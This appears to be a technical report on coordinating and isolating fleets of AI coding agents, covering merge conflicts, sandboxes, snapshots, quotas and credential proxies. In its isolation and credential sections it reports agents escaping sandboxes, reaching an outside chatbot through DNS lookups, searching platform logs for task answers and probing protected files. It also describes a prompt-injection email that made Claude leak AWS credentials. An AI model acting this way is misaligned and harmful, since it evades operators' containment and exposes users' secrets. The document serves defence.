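Researchers have to run tests on the combined code to find semantic conflicts. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in real open-source libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature in its own copy of the code, and the two could message each other. The researchers then merged the changes and ran the tests for both features. For comparison, they also had one agent build both features.

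| Model | One agent builds both features | Two agents build one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6% | 13.3% |

On a subset of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Khatua and colleagues chose features that were likely to clash, and even the reference solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks. The results therefore measure how badly agents handled conflicts, but not how often conflicts come up. Some of the failures were textual conflicts that an automatic repair step couldn't fix. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

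Messages between the agents reduced the number of textual conflicts but not the number of failures. GPT-5 succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without them. Agents that named exact files and line numbers were better at avoiding conflicting edits, but their code still didn't always work together. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but failed because they hadn't discussed which values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs closely. The most common cause, in 42% of them, was that an agent knew what the other was doing but didn't account for it in its code.

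Xia and colleagues measured semantic conflicts more strictly. They ran the same set of tests on change A, on change B and on the two combined, and counted only the failures that were new in the combination:

Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|

Each F is the set of tests that fail. Using the same tests every time turned out to be important. At first the researchers ran only A's tests on A and only B's tests on B. If B alone broke one of A's tests, they didn't see the failure until they tested the combination, and wrongly counted it as a conflict.

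Researchers began with 417 pairs of related pull requests that the developers of Django, a web framework, had already merged. Agents redid both tasks in each pair separately, and one of 834 runs had a new failure in the combined code. The researchers then wrote tasks in which one change altered a Django helper function, for instance by renaming it, while an agent unaware of the change wrote code that used the function. Of these 108 runs, 105 had a new failure.

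Neither result shows how often semantic conflicts happen in a working fleet. The first is probably too low, since Django's developers had already made the original changes compatible and the researchers had dropped pairs with textual conflicts. The second comes from tasks designed to fail. Measuring the real rate would require collecting agents' changes before anyone reviews or repairs them.

A short message describing the altered function prevented the failure in 89 of the 108 runs. CooperBench's messages didn't help in this way, perhaps because its agents were describing work in progress. Xia and colleagues generated their message from a finished change, so it was complete and accurate.

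### Deciding in advance who edits what

One way to prevent conflicts is to separate the tasks before any agent starts. Cursor's planners did this by judgement, while Muku uses an algorithm:

1. For each task, list the files it will change and the interfaces it relies on. (An interface is anything that other code depends on, such as a function's name or a field's format.)
2. If task A changes an interface that task B relies on, mark A to merge before B, and tell B's agent what the new interface will be.
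3. If several tasks want to change the same file, give it to the first and tell the other agents to keep out of it.
4. Sort the tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. If some tasks depend on each other in a circle, ignore one of the links.
5. Go through the sorted list and put each task in the earliest batch where no other task changes the same files. Tasks in one batch can run at the same time.

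In the invoice example, the rename merges first, and the agent writing the new function knows about `amountCents` before it starts. Muku tested this with real agents. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a working program in all 15 runs with the plan and in none of 15 without it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, succeeded in three of five runs with the plan and in none without it. In nine scripted scenarios with simulated agents, all nine succeeded with the plan and one succeeded without it.

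Other agents got a warning that a teammate might be editing the file, and they failed every time. The warning was vague, while the plan included the new field's name, so the experiment doesn't show whether a detailed warning would have worked as well as the plan.

The algorithm also needs to know which files each task will change. Muku listed them by hand, which would be slow for hundreds of tasks. The agents followed the plan in a separate test, where none of the five edited a file it had been told to leave alone.

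Muku didn't measure how much the plan reduces parallel work, but Subramanian and colleagues did for a similar method. They replayed 19,397 pull requests from 97 repositories and delayed those that seemed likely to change the same files as work already in progress.

| Schedule | File overlaps avoided (median) | Extra time to finish everything (median) |
|---|---|---|
| One pull request at a time | 100% | 167.3% |
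| Delay predicted overlaps | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| Delay overlaps, with perfect foresight | 100% | 33.4% |

Much of this waiting would be unnecessary, because only 21.1% of the 5,936 pairs that had a source file in common had a textual conflict when the researchers merged them. Separating agents by file also doesn't prevent semantic conflicts between files unless someone has listed the interfaces too.

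### Checking each edit before it happens

Another approach lets agents choose their own edits but requires permission first. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system in which a planner model declares which parts of which files each agent will change. Ordinary code then compares the declarations. If two overlap, one agent has to wait for the other to finish.

Nikolaev tested this on 30 pairs of CooperBench tasks, with three runs of each pair. Half of the pairs were labelled as conflicting. A strict version reserved everything that an agent might change. A flexible version reserved only what the agent was sure to change, and the agent had to claim anything else when it needed to change it.

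| Method | Runs where both features worked | Runs where one agent had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 21 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claim Plane, strict | 45 of 90 | 87 of 90 |
| Claim Plane, flexible | 20 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Always one agent at a time | 45 of 90 | 90 of 90 |

The strict version more than doubled the success rate, but only by giving up almost all the parallel work. Even for pairs labelled as not conflicting, it made one agent wait in 42 of 45 runs. Nikolaev estimates that it takes an average of 188 seconds per pair, compared with 134 for unchecked parallel work and 181 for running the agents in turn. On this evidence, there is little reason to use the strict version instead of running agents in turn when they are likely to conflict.

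The flexible version distinguished the two kinds of pair better, but it stopped 46 of the 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something outside its declaration. In 45 of those 46 cases, the declaration named the right file but the wrong part of it. Programmers often discover what they need to change only after they start, and agents in this system could not extend their declarations. Allowing extensions might keep more of the parallel work, but nobody has tested this. The study is also small, with 30 pairs from only seven CooperBench tasks.

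Huang (2026), in *ATM*, goes further and tries to let two agents edit the same file safely. An agent proposes an edit, and a program called a broker compares it with the edits already in progress. Somewhat simplified, the checks run in this order:

1. If both edits change the same unit of code, such as a function, block the new one.
2. If both affect a shared resource, such as a generated file, block the new edit or put it in a queue.
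3. If one edit changes something that the other reads, put the new edit in a queue.
4. If the edits are in different files, let both go ahead.
5. If they are in separate parts of one file, combine them and have a single program write the result.
6. If the parts are unclear, divide the code into smaller pieces and compare again. If that doesn't settle it, refuse the edit but save it for later.

The broker made the expected decision in all 42 comparisons across 20 test scenarios. This mostly shows that the software follows its own rules, because the expected answers came from a specification written for the same project. A decision took less than a tenth of a millisecond, but combining and writing the edits took up to about 0.3 seconds in 95% of cases. Huang reports four results in which the system held up work unnecessarily, but doesn't measure how much slower a whole project would become.

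Outside the benchmark, the evidence for same-file editing comes from a handful of cases. In one, the broker correctly combined two agents' edits to a single file. In another, it approved both edits, and a later check caught the conflict. A bigger limitation for fleets is that ATM covers only agents that share one working folder or a similar controlled environment. It doesn't handle separate clones or pull requests, which Stripe's and GitHub's agents use.

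### Keeping agents off the same task

Two agents can also waste effort by doing the same task. Git often won't reveal this. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, Subramanian and colleagues found that 79.6% had no edited file in common.

*Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) describes grite, a system that stores task records inside Git, separately from the code. An agent that wants a task first takes a lease on it, which works like a lock but expires after a set time, so a crashed agent can't hold a task forever. When the agent finishes, it marks the task as done. Grite records every action as a new entry in a log, and agents exchange entries through Git's normal fetch and push. Two agents with the same entries always get the same list of tasks, whatever order they received the entries in, so the system doesn't need a central server.

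Sarkar ran 32 simulated agents under three sets of rules:

| Rules | Completed work that repeated a finished task | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Leases only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Leases and a record of finished tasks | 0% | 8.00 |

Leases alone didn't help much because they only stop two agents from doing the same task at the same time. Once the first agent releases its lease, another can pick up the task and do it again. Carlini's compiler agents also deleted each claim when the task was done, but the other agents could presumably tell from the passing test that the work was finished.

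Coordination didn't reduce the overall amount of parallel work in this test, because agents that couldn't get one task moved on to another. Real projects have fewer interchangeable tasks. The simulated agents were simple programs that picked from an abstract list and wrote no code, so the size of the gain may be quite different with real agents. The simulated agents also always respected the leases, which grite can't enforce. Grite also doesn't prevent conflicts between different tasks.

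### Merge queues

CI usually tests a pull request against the main version as it stands at that moment. If one pull request renames an invoice field and another adds a function that uses the old name, both can pass while they wait for review, and the main version breaks once both have merged. A merge queue prevents this by testing each change together with the ones ahead of it.

*Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025) gives an example of a queue with three pull requests. The queue tests the first on top of the main version, the second with the first also applied, and the third with the first two also applied. It runs all three tests at the same time, without waiting for the earlier changes to pass. If all three pass, they can all merge. If the first fails, the queue has to cancel the other two tests, which included the faulty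 change, and restart them without it.

In a long queue, a few failures can force many changes to be retested. If each change independently has a 95% chance of passing, there is only a 38% chance that all 19 changes ahead of the twentieth will pass. If any of them fails, the twentieth has to be tested again.

According to Juloori, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CI at Scale*, GitHub's and GitLab's queues prepare only for success in this way. They also restart tests when the failed change had nothing to do with the ones behind it. The engineers work at Uber, whose own system, SubmitQueue, prepares for failures too. It can test the third change in line in four ways: with both changes ahead of it, with only the first, with only the second, or with neither. The nth change has 2^(n−1) such combinations, which is soon far too many to run. SubmitQueue therefore estimates how likely it is to need each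 result. In the simplest case, it needs the test with both earlier changes only if both pass, so the probability is

P(first passes) × P(second passes).

It runs the most likely combinations first. It also works out which changes affect unrelated parts of the code, and tests those independently.

Even so, SubmitQueue stopped an estimated 40–65% of builds in Uber's main repositories before they finished, to run more promising ones. Juloori and colleagues then added predictions of how long each build would take and stopped running builds for unlikely combinations of changes. Use of CI resources fell by about 53%, and the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37%.

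These results come from a company where more than 4,000 engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a month. A fleet of agents can submit changes much faster. Cursor's browser project peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. If its tests had taken ten minutes, about 167 changes would have been in testing at any moment. Even if 99% of changes passed, the first test result for the last change in line would have had less than a one-in-five chance of remaining valid. At that pace, a queue would have to test unrelated changes independently, as Uber's does, or test many changes as one batch.

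A merge queue also catches only what the tests cover. If no test reads a cached price after a bulk update, the queue will merge both changes from Xia and colleagues' example. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for handling many related pull requests at once, notes that a queue can also reject changes that work only together. For example, one pull request might make a server require a new field while another makes the app send it. If each fails its tests without the other, the queue rejects the first and then the second. The queue may also merge two solutions to the same problem if both pass.

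## What separates one agent from another and from the host?

Giving each agent its own copy of the code keeps its edits separate from other agents' edits until they are merged. It doesn't stop an agent from reading another agent's files, tampering with them or crashing the machine that both run on. Whether an agent can do these things depends on what software the agents share, above all whether they share an operating-system kernel.

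### Four levels of separation

A worktree gives an agent its own folder, which prevents editing accidents but offers no security, because nothing keeps the agent inside that folder. Agents that run under the same user account can open each other's folders. They can also read credentials that the user's other programs keep in configuration files or environment variables, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out. Worktrees of one repository share its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. An agent that edits a hook changes what Git does in every other agent's worktree.

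A container is a group of processes that the Linux kernel allows to see only their own files, processes and network connections. All the containers on a machine still send their system calls (requests to open a file, start a program and so on) to the same kernel, so a kernel bug can let an agent escape. In May, AWS (2026) warned customers about a group of such bugs, known as "copy.fail", that let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. E2B, which sells hosted sandboxes, says containers were especially exposed because the attack alters the copy of a file that the kernel keeps in memory, and every container on the machine uses the same copy. E2B benefits from this comparison because it gives each of its sandboxes a separate kernel, but its reasoning is sound.

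Agents can also crash a shared kernel by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents, with up to 380,000 sandboxes running at once. One agent there searched every file on its machine for some text, and the search reached a special file that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel.

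gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It is an ordinary program that answers most of the container's system calls itself and passes on only a limited set of requests. An attacker has to break gVisor first, and then still has to get past the host's kernel. The drawback is that gVisor doesn't reproduce everything Linux does.

A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel controls only its own machine. To escape, it must also exploit a flaw in the processor's virtualisation features, in the host software that manages them, or in the program that imitates the machine's disk and network card. Firecracker, AWS's open-source microVM software, imitates very few devices, which leaves little code to attack. A full virtual machine has the same kind of boundary but usually imitates more hardware.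 DeepSeek uses full virtual machines for tasks that need a different operating system, such as Android.

According to *Tide* (2026), most hosted agent platforms choose microVMs because one physical machine serves agents from many customers. Cognition also chose microVMs for Devin, and its version took more than a year of engineering.

### What stronger separation costs

*Nanvix* (2026) reports how long several systems took to start a small web server and answer its first request, and how long a request took once the server was running.

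| System | First start (median) | Start from a snapshot (median) | Request to a running server (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process, no sandbox | 3 ms | not tested | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | not tested | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | 1,055 ms | 69 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Cloud Hypervisor, another virtual machine system | 1,048 ms | 41 ms | 0.20 ms |

A microVM takes about a second to boot from scratch, but one that starts from a snapshot, a saved copy of an already booted machine, starts faster than a fresh gVisor sandbox. gVisor also had the slowest requests in the table because its kernel has to handle each one.

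None of these delays matters much to a coding agent, which spends far longer waiting for its model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new connection and slowed sequential file reads by 20–40%, while each model call took 500 to 3,000 ms.

Preparing the software inside the sandbox can take much longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the start-up time of a container whose image, the package of files it starts from, was not yet on the machine. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, 15 of them to download and unpack one layer of the image. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) found that start-up times for a hosted sandbox and a cloud virtual machine differed by a factor of up to 110 when the task was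 trivial. When the task included copying a repository, applying a patch and running tests, the gap shrank to a factor of about 1.9. The smaller figure is more persuasive because the researchers work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, and that figure makes their kind of product look less impressive.

The bigger drawback of microVMs is their memory use. Huang and colleagues report that one of DeepSeek's machines can run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. Each microVM needs its own kernel and tends to keep its own copy of file data already in the host's memory. It also keeps memory it no longer needs unless configured to return it. The processor is rarely the limit, since about 90% of both kinds of sandbox used 5% or less of the processor time they had requested.

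A fleet can use different boundaries between different agents. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, so a kernel crash stops the containers in one virtual machine but not the whole host. A company could similarly put agents that work on the same code with the same permissions in containers that share a virtual machine, and keep agents with different access in separate virtual machines.

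*Sandlock* (2026) describes a lighter sandbox that restricts an ordinary process through rules in the shared kernel and adds only about 5 ms to a command's startup time. It is meant for a developer's workstation, but the paper recommends a microVM when hostile code from several customers runs on one machine.

### Deleting the machine or saving it

Deleting the sandbox after each task removes most of what an agent leaves behind. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, recommends one short-lived sandbox per session because a reused sandbox can carry files from one user's session into another's.

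Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes a strict version:

1. Each job gets its own Firecracker microVM, with a base image that the agent can't change.
2. The system copies the project's files in, but leaves out Git's history and common kinds of credential file.
3. Anything the agent writes outside the project folder stays in memory and disappears with the machine.
4. The agent's changes to the project leave as a patch, and the system checks each file before applying it.

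This suits a job that finishes without pausing. DeepSeek's sandboxes last a median of 15 to 17 minutes, but the longest 1% last over three hours, and an agent may have to wait days for review. Keeping idle machines running wastes memory, so DeepSeek can snapshot a microVM and shut it down, as Cognition does with Devin's machines. The next request restarts it.

A snapshot can also save work that isn't in Git. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested this by having agents take over a half-finished repair that depended on a database outside the code. The agents succeeded in four of five runs with a snapshot of the whole machine, but in none with only the code changes or from a clean start. The researchers designed the task to depend on the database, so the result is weak evidence of how often snapshots matter in ordinary work.

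### What a snapshot can bring back

A memory snapshot contains whatever the agent's programs had in memory when it was taken, including passwords and access tokens. Deleting a credentials file beforehand doesn't help if a running program has already read it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that E2B's snapshots include memory and running processes, remain until someone deletes them, and can each be used to start several new sandboxes. Every agent started from a snapshot could therefore receive a token that the original agent held.

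Tampered files and any malicious programs that were running survive in the same way. If an attacker's instructions are in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session, the agent will read them again after the machine is restored. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more of their state between sessions.

Restoring an older snapshot can also undo a security fix. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the cleaned code and records that it passed. If a rollback restores the old files but not the agent's old memory, the agent still has the passing result and may release the infected code. The researchers used this method to get past a malware check in Hermes, an agent whose rollback restores project files but only part of the conversation.

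Snapshots of a whole machine avoid that mismatch because they restore files and memory together, but they can't reverse anything outside the machine. *ACRFence* (2026) tested Claude Code's built-in checkpoints with a different model, Qwen3-32B. In all ten runs with a restore, the agent repeated an action it had already completed, which it did in none of the ten runs without checkpoints. A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used, so the service that accepts the approval must record that it has been used.

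DeepSeek has seen agents search for leftover data, including some that looked through the platform's logs for answers to their tasks. When DeepSeek turns a sandbox into a reusable image, it first removes the data left over from building it, and it uses separate accounts for the agents that build images and the agents that run in them. A company that saves its agents' machines could also give snapshots an expiry date, replace credentials when a machine resumes, and repeat any security scan after a rollback. It is safest to keep secrets off the machine entirely, which depends on how credentials are designed.

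### Leaks through shared files

Sandboxes with separate kernels may still read the same files on the host. The host keeps recently read file data in memory, in its page cache, which makes later reads of that data faster. An agent can time its own reads to find out whether another sandbox has recently used the same file. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked across containers, gVisor and virtual machines wherever the sandboxes shared files that the host kept in its cache. In one test, the researchers could tell which of several actions someone had taken on a WordPress site. Bypassing the host's cache, or giving each sandbox its own storage device, greatly weakened or removed the timing signal.

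This leak reveals activity, not the contents of files. It should matter little to a company whose agents all work on the same code, but more to a hosted platform with many customers. Preventing it also takes more memory. DeepSeek's microVMs deliberately share the host's copy of their base files, which cut peak memory use by 40.2% in a test. Abudraham and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek's platform, but their results suggest that this kind of sharing could leak activity.

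A related attack can confirm a guess about another customer's private data. Some platforms save space by storing identical parts of different snapshots only once. *SnapShare* (2026) explains that an attacker can put the guessed data in their own snapshot and measure how quickly it loads. A fast load suggests that the other customer has the same data. *SnapShare* proposes sharing only content that the operator has approved, such as public base images, and keeping everything else separate even when it is identical. The scheme doesn't protect passwords contained in approved images.

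Shared files that agents can change are more dangerous. A build cache stores downloaded packages and compiled code so that later builds don't have to download or compile them again. If one agent puts a tampered package in the cache, other agents will run it inside their own microVMs, even though nothing has broken the isolation between the machines. A volume, a disk that several sandboxes can use, carries the same risk.

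The usual protection is to make the shared part read-only and give each agent a private place for its changes. DeepSeek stacks the operating system, the code and the tools as read-only layers, with a writable layer for each sandbox on top. A trusted build job can update the shared cache, while agents can only read it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also has each sandbox request its image by a digest, a fingerprint of the image's contents, so nobody can substitute a different image under the same name.

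### When one agent uses up the machine

An agent can stop others from working without touching their files, by using up a resource they share. Memory is often the first to run out. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the memory use of coding agents on 144 tasks. The agent software itself used about 185 MB, but running tests or installing packages could push the total to 2 to 4 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme case, an agent that averaged 264 MB briefly needed 4,060 MB.

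Linux can set a soft and a hard memory limit on a container. The kernel slows the container down and tries to recover memory at the soft limit, and kills processes at the hard limit. Zheng and colleagues found that no single hard limit works well. Setting it at peak usage leaves over 90% of the memory idle, while setting it at average usage can kill the agent in the middle of a test run and lose its conversation. They propose a separate limit for each command, based on the agent's estimate of the memory the command will need. In an early test, this reduced the slowest response times for high-priority agents by 29%.

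*TenonAgent* (2026) instead holds agents back when memory is growing too fast. With 8 GB for all the agents, its full system had no out-of-memory failures. Without control of memory growth, there were three, and the whole workload took 44% longer.

The memory limit has to cover everything the agent starts. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) capped each process at about 5.7 GiB on a machine with 64 GiB. This stops one runaway program, but twelve programs at the cap would still need more memory than the machine has. A limit on the whole container prevents this, and a limit on the number of processes stops an agent from starting new ones endlessly.

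A disk quota needs to include logs and saved output as well as the agent's own files. One of DeepSeek's agents ran `yes`, a command that prints the same line forever, and the platform saved tens of gigabytes of its output. Another agent, trying to read protected files, damaged the file system so badly that it shut down, which a quota wouldn't have prevented.

Other limits apply to a whole account. If every agent uses the same account with a model provider, one agent stuck in a loop can use up the allowance for all of them. A proxy that counts each agent's calls can stop that agent before this happens. People's attention can also need a quota. Ghosh's system lets each sandbox have at most 16 requests waiting for human approval.

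DeepSeek arranges quotas in a hierarchy. A project has a total allowance and can pass part of it to smaller projects, including ones that agents create, but none can exceed the allowance of the project above it. Each machine rejects new sandboxes when it is short of capacity, and sandboxes stop after a set time so that forgotten ones don't hold memory indefinitely.

### Do the standard parts hold?

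Anthropic has used three of these designs. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container. Claude Code uses a process sandbox on the developer's computer. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, uses a full virtual machine because its users may not be able to judge whether a command is safe. Anthropic recommends stronger isolation when users are less able to supervise, which implies that an unattended fleet of agents needs strong isolation.

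The standard components held, but at least two parts of Anthropic's own code failed. The proxy let data out, and Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, which let an attacker's project run commands before the user could refuse.

Failures at other companies in 2026 follow the same pattern, and in the two cases below the isolation mechanism itself did not fail. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that the firm Pillar Security found a flaw in Cursor, Codex and two Google tools: an agent could write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. Three vendors have issued patches. Aikido's *e2b is vulnerable to Command Injection* describes a flaw in E2B's client library, which customers use to create sandboxes. The library inserted settings into a command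 without making them safe first, so a malicious setting could run extra commands inside the new sandbox. Version 2.20.1 fixes this.

But the standard components had serious flaws too. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error in Firecracker that could let someone with full control of a microVM crash the program running it, or possibly run code on the host. Firecracker includes a second barrier for this situation, called the jailer, but a few months earlier AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) had reported a flaw in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Upgrading to a corrected version fixes both flaws. Neither bulletin reports a break-in, so they are compatible with Anthropic's experience that these components held in use.

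In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times, even after the tester had updated the software. The model had been told to escape, and the virtual machine wasn't a Firecracker microVM, so the test doesn't show how likely a coding agent is to escape during normal work. Still, a company shouldn't rely on the virtual machine alone, particularly if the host also holds valuable credentials or can reach important systems.

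Anthropic's finding therefore helps a company decide where to look first for its own mistakes, but it is a poor reason to delay updating the standard parts. It also provides little evidence about attacks between customers on a hosted platform. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative study of sandbox products, excludes those attacks and covers only the case where one operator runs untrusted code on its own machines.

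## Which credentials and network access should an agent have?

A coding agent has to reach outside its sandbox to call its model, download packages, fetch code and push its changes. Most of the services it uses for this require a credential, such as a password, key or token, and most credentials work for anyone who has a copy. So even a perfect sandbox doesn't help much if the agent inside holds a powerful key and can send it to a stranger.

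### One key for the whole fleet

The simplest setup is to create one long-lived key and put it in every sandbox. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day this way, and each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking its credentials. (That rate is only an illustration.) The chance that the key leaks on any given day is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%,

and over 30 days it is about 95%. If every session had its own key, just as many keys would leak, but each would give an attacker only what that one session could reach.

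A shared key also makes it hard to tell which agent did what. If a branch disappears, GitHub's log shows the same key that every agent uses. Revoking a leaked key stops every agent, so the company has to choose between an outage and leaving the leaked key active while it prepares a new one.

Keys can spread without any attacker. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key pasted into a prompt can end up in the conversation history, logs, error messages, the agent's stored memory and the code it writes. NVIDIA's tutorial *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* has the user paste a GitHub token into the conversation, though it also links to a safer method.

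*Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes keeping agents' keys in hardware, calls today's agent credentials "the worst kind" because they are easy to copy and grant too much access. There is no standard alternative yet. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, found that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on securing coding agents, lists only two papers on how agents get credentials and pass them on.

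### A token for each session

The alternative is to give each session its own token, which expires soon and allows only what the task needs. GitHub supports this through GitHub Apps, which are identities that a company registers for programs instead of people. It works like this:

1. The company installs the app on its repositories and sets the most that it may do. The app's private key stays with the orchestrator.
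2. When a session starts, the orchestrator requests a token for one repository and lists the permissions the task needs, such as writing code.
3. GitHub issues a token that expires after one hour and can't exceed the app's own permissions.
4. The orchestrator revokes the token when the session ends, or earlier if something goes wrong. Other sessions carry on.

The orchestrator has to specify these limits when it requests a token. According to GitHub, a request that lists no permissions returns a token with all of the app's permissions, and one token can cover up to 500 named repositories. An orchestrator that omits these limits could therefore issue thousands of short-lived tokens, each as powerful as the shared key.

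Judging by DeepSeek's sandboxes, a one-hour token should be enough for most sessions, and the orchestrator can issue a fresh one to the few that run longer. Temporary AWS credentials can last as little as 15 minutes. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) shows how to limit such a credential to a single action on a single resource, such as adding a rule to one firewall.

A short token lifetime helps when someone later finds the token in a log or a saved machine. It doesn't help against an attacker who acts at once, because they can copy a repository in much less than an hour. Limiting the token to certain repositories and actions helps in both cases.

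Agents that start other agents, like the planners in Cursor's browser project, need a way to pass on some of their access. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) proposes a broker that issues a new token each time one agent delegates to another. The new token grants less access than the one before and works only for the agent that receives it. Revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it, so an operator can cut off one planner and all its workers without affecting the rest of the fleet.

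Anthropic gives each Claude Cowork session a token with reduced access, which it can revoke without affecting the user's own. The company hasn't settled whether agents should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users.

### Keeping the secret out of the sandbox

A session token is still a secret that the agent can read and send away. A credential proxy removes that risk by keeping the real token on a machine or in a process that the agent can't reach. Ghosh's Tracekit Box, the system that runs each job in a fresh microVM, shows how this works in detail:

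1. The operator gives the GitHub token to a program on the host and ties it to one address, `api.github.com`, and one header, `Authorization`. (Headers are labelled lines at the start of a web request.)
2. Inside the microVM, the variable that would normally hold the token contains a placeholder: `tkbox_GH_` followed by 32 hexadecimal digits.
3. The agent makes its request as usual, with the placeholder in place of the token. The microVM has no network card, so the request can only go to a proxy on the host.
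4. If the request is for `api.github.com` and the placeholder is in the `Authorization` header, the proxy swaps in the real token and forwards the request.
5. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic that the proxy can read, the proxy blocks the request and records the attempt.
6. The proxy removes any copy of the token from GitHub's reply before the agent receives it.

Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt a request before changing it. Tracekit Box creates a separate certificate authority for each microVM to trust, valid only for the addresses tied to a secret. For other encrypted sites, the proxy by default reads only the address. An agent could send the placeholder to one of those sites, but it would be useless to the recipient.

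The proxy also controls where the agent can connect. A request to an unlisted site fails unless a person approves it within two minutes. The host looks up all site names because lookups can carry data out. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a research agent had used such lookups to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox whose network filter didn't cover them. The proxy always blocks the cloud metadata address, where many cloud machines can fetch their own credentials.

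Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real hardware. In one, a test server received the real secret while the microVM held only the placeholder. In another, the proxy blocked the placeholder because it was in the wrong header.

Ghosh also fuzzed the code, feeding it large amounts of malformed input, and found nine bugs, six of them in the proxy. The worst could have made the proxy attach the real secret to a request for a different site. Ghosh has fixed all nine bugs, but they support Anthropic's warning that home-made proxies deserve the most suspicion.

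The checks were scripted, and nobody has yet told a capable agent in the box to try to get a secret out. Ghosh ran only a handful of boxes on one host and didn't measure how much the proxy slows requests, so there is no evidence yet on how the proxy would perform with a fleet of agents.

Tracekit Box isn't the only agent sandbox that protects credentials, though the paper presents this protection as something several others lack. Docker's *Credentials* describes a similar proxy, which uses the placeholder `proxy-managed`. For Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic uses a proxy that adds a stored key after a request has left the virtual machine, and a second proxy that does the same for GitHub.

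A hidden key can still be shared, however. A key stored in one of Anthropic's cloud environments applies to every session there, whoever started it. The outside service receives the same key from all those agents, and deleting the key cuts off all of them.

Hiding a key also doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested the company's own credential vault with 16 probes. The probes searched the usual files and variables for keys, and sent requests to sites that repeat back whatever they receive. None found a key.

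One connection in the researchers' tests failed because the vault put the key in a header when the service expected it in the web address, but nothing leaked. The researchers used their own judgement to score the risk from eight threats on a scale of 1 to 25. The vault cut the score for pasting a secret into a prompt from 25 to 4. It cut the score for a key with too many permissions only from 20 to 15, because an agent that can't read a key can still use it to delete a repository.

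OpenAI's Codex cloud doesn't need a proxy because a setup script uses the secrets to install private packages, and OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. This is simple, but the agent can't call any service that needs one of those secrets while it works. For companies that build their own sandboxes, OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a proxy for outside services. It also recommends that the one key left in the sandbox should only be able to connect it to OpenAI, because the agent's code can read the key.

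### The phishing exercise

A company can't rely on the model's judgement to protect credentials. In one exercise, Anthropic tricked one of its own employees with an ordinary-looking email asking for help. The email contained a prompt that made Claude send out the employee's AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Every run used the same prompt, so 96% isn't a general success rate for phishing, but Claude clearly didn't detect anything suspicious in the instruction.

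Claude models are usually much harder to trick. Anthropic reports that in a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. Those defences depend heavily on what the user wants. In the phishing exercise, the user pasted in the instruction, so a filter that compared Claude's actions with the user's request would have detected no mismatch. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script.

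Asking the employee for permission probably wouldn't have helped either, since they believed the task was genuine. A file boundary that kept the credentials file out of reach, or a network rule that blocked the outside address, would have stopped the leak whatever Claude or the employee believed.

A cloud sandbox has no personal credentials file, but it may have a metadata address that returns the machine's credentials. Ghosh and Kenney et al. both checked that their sandboxes couldn't reach it. An orchestrator should block this address too, because an engineer who falls for a similar email could give the prompt to a hundred agents at once.

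### What a domain allowlist does

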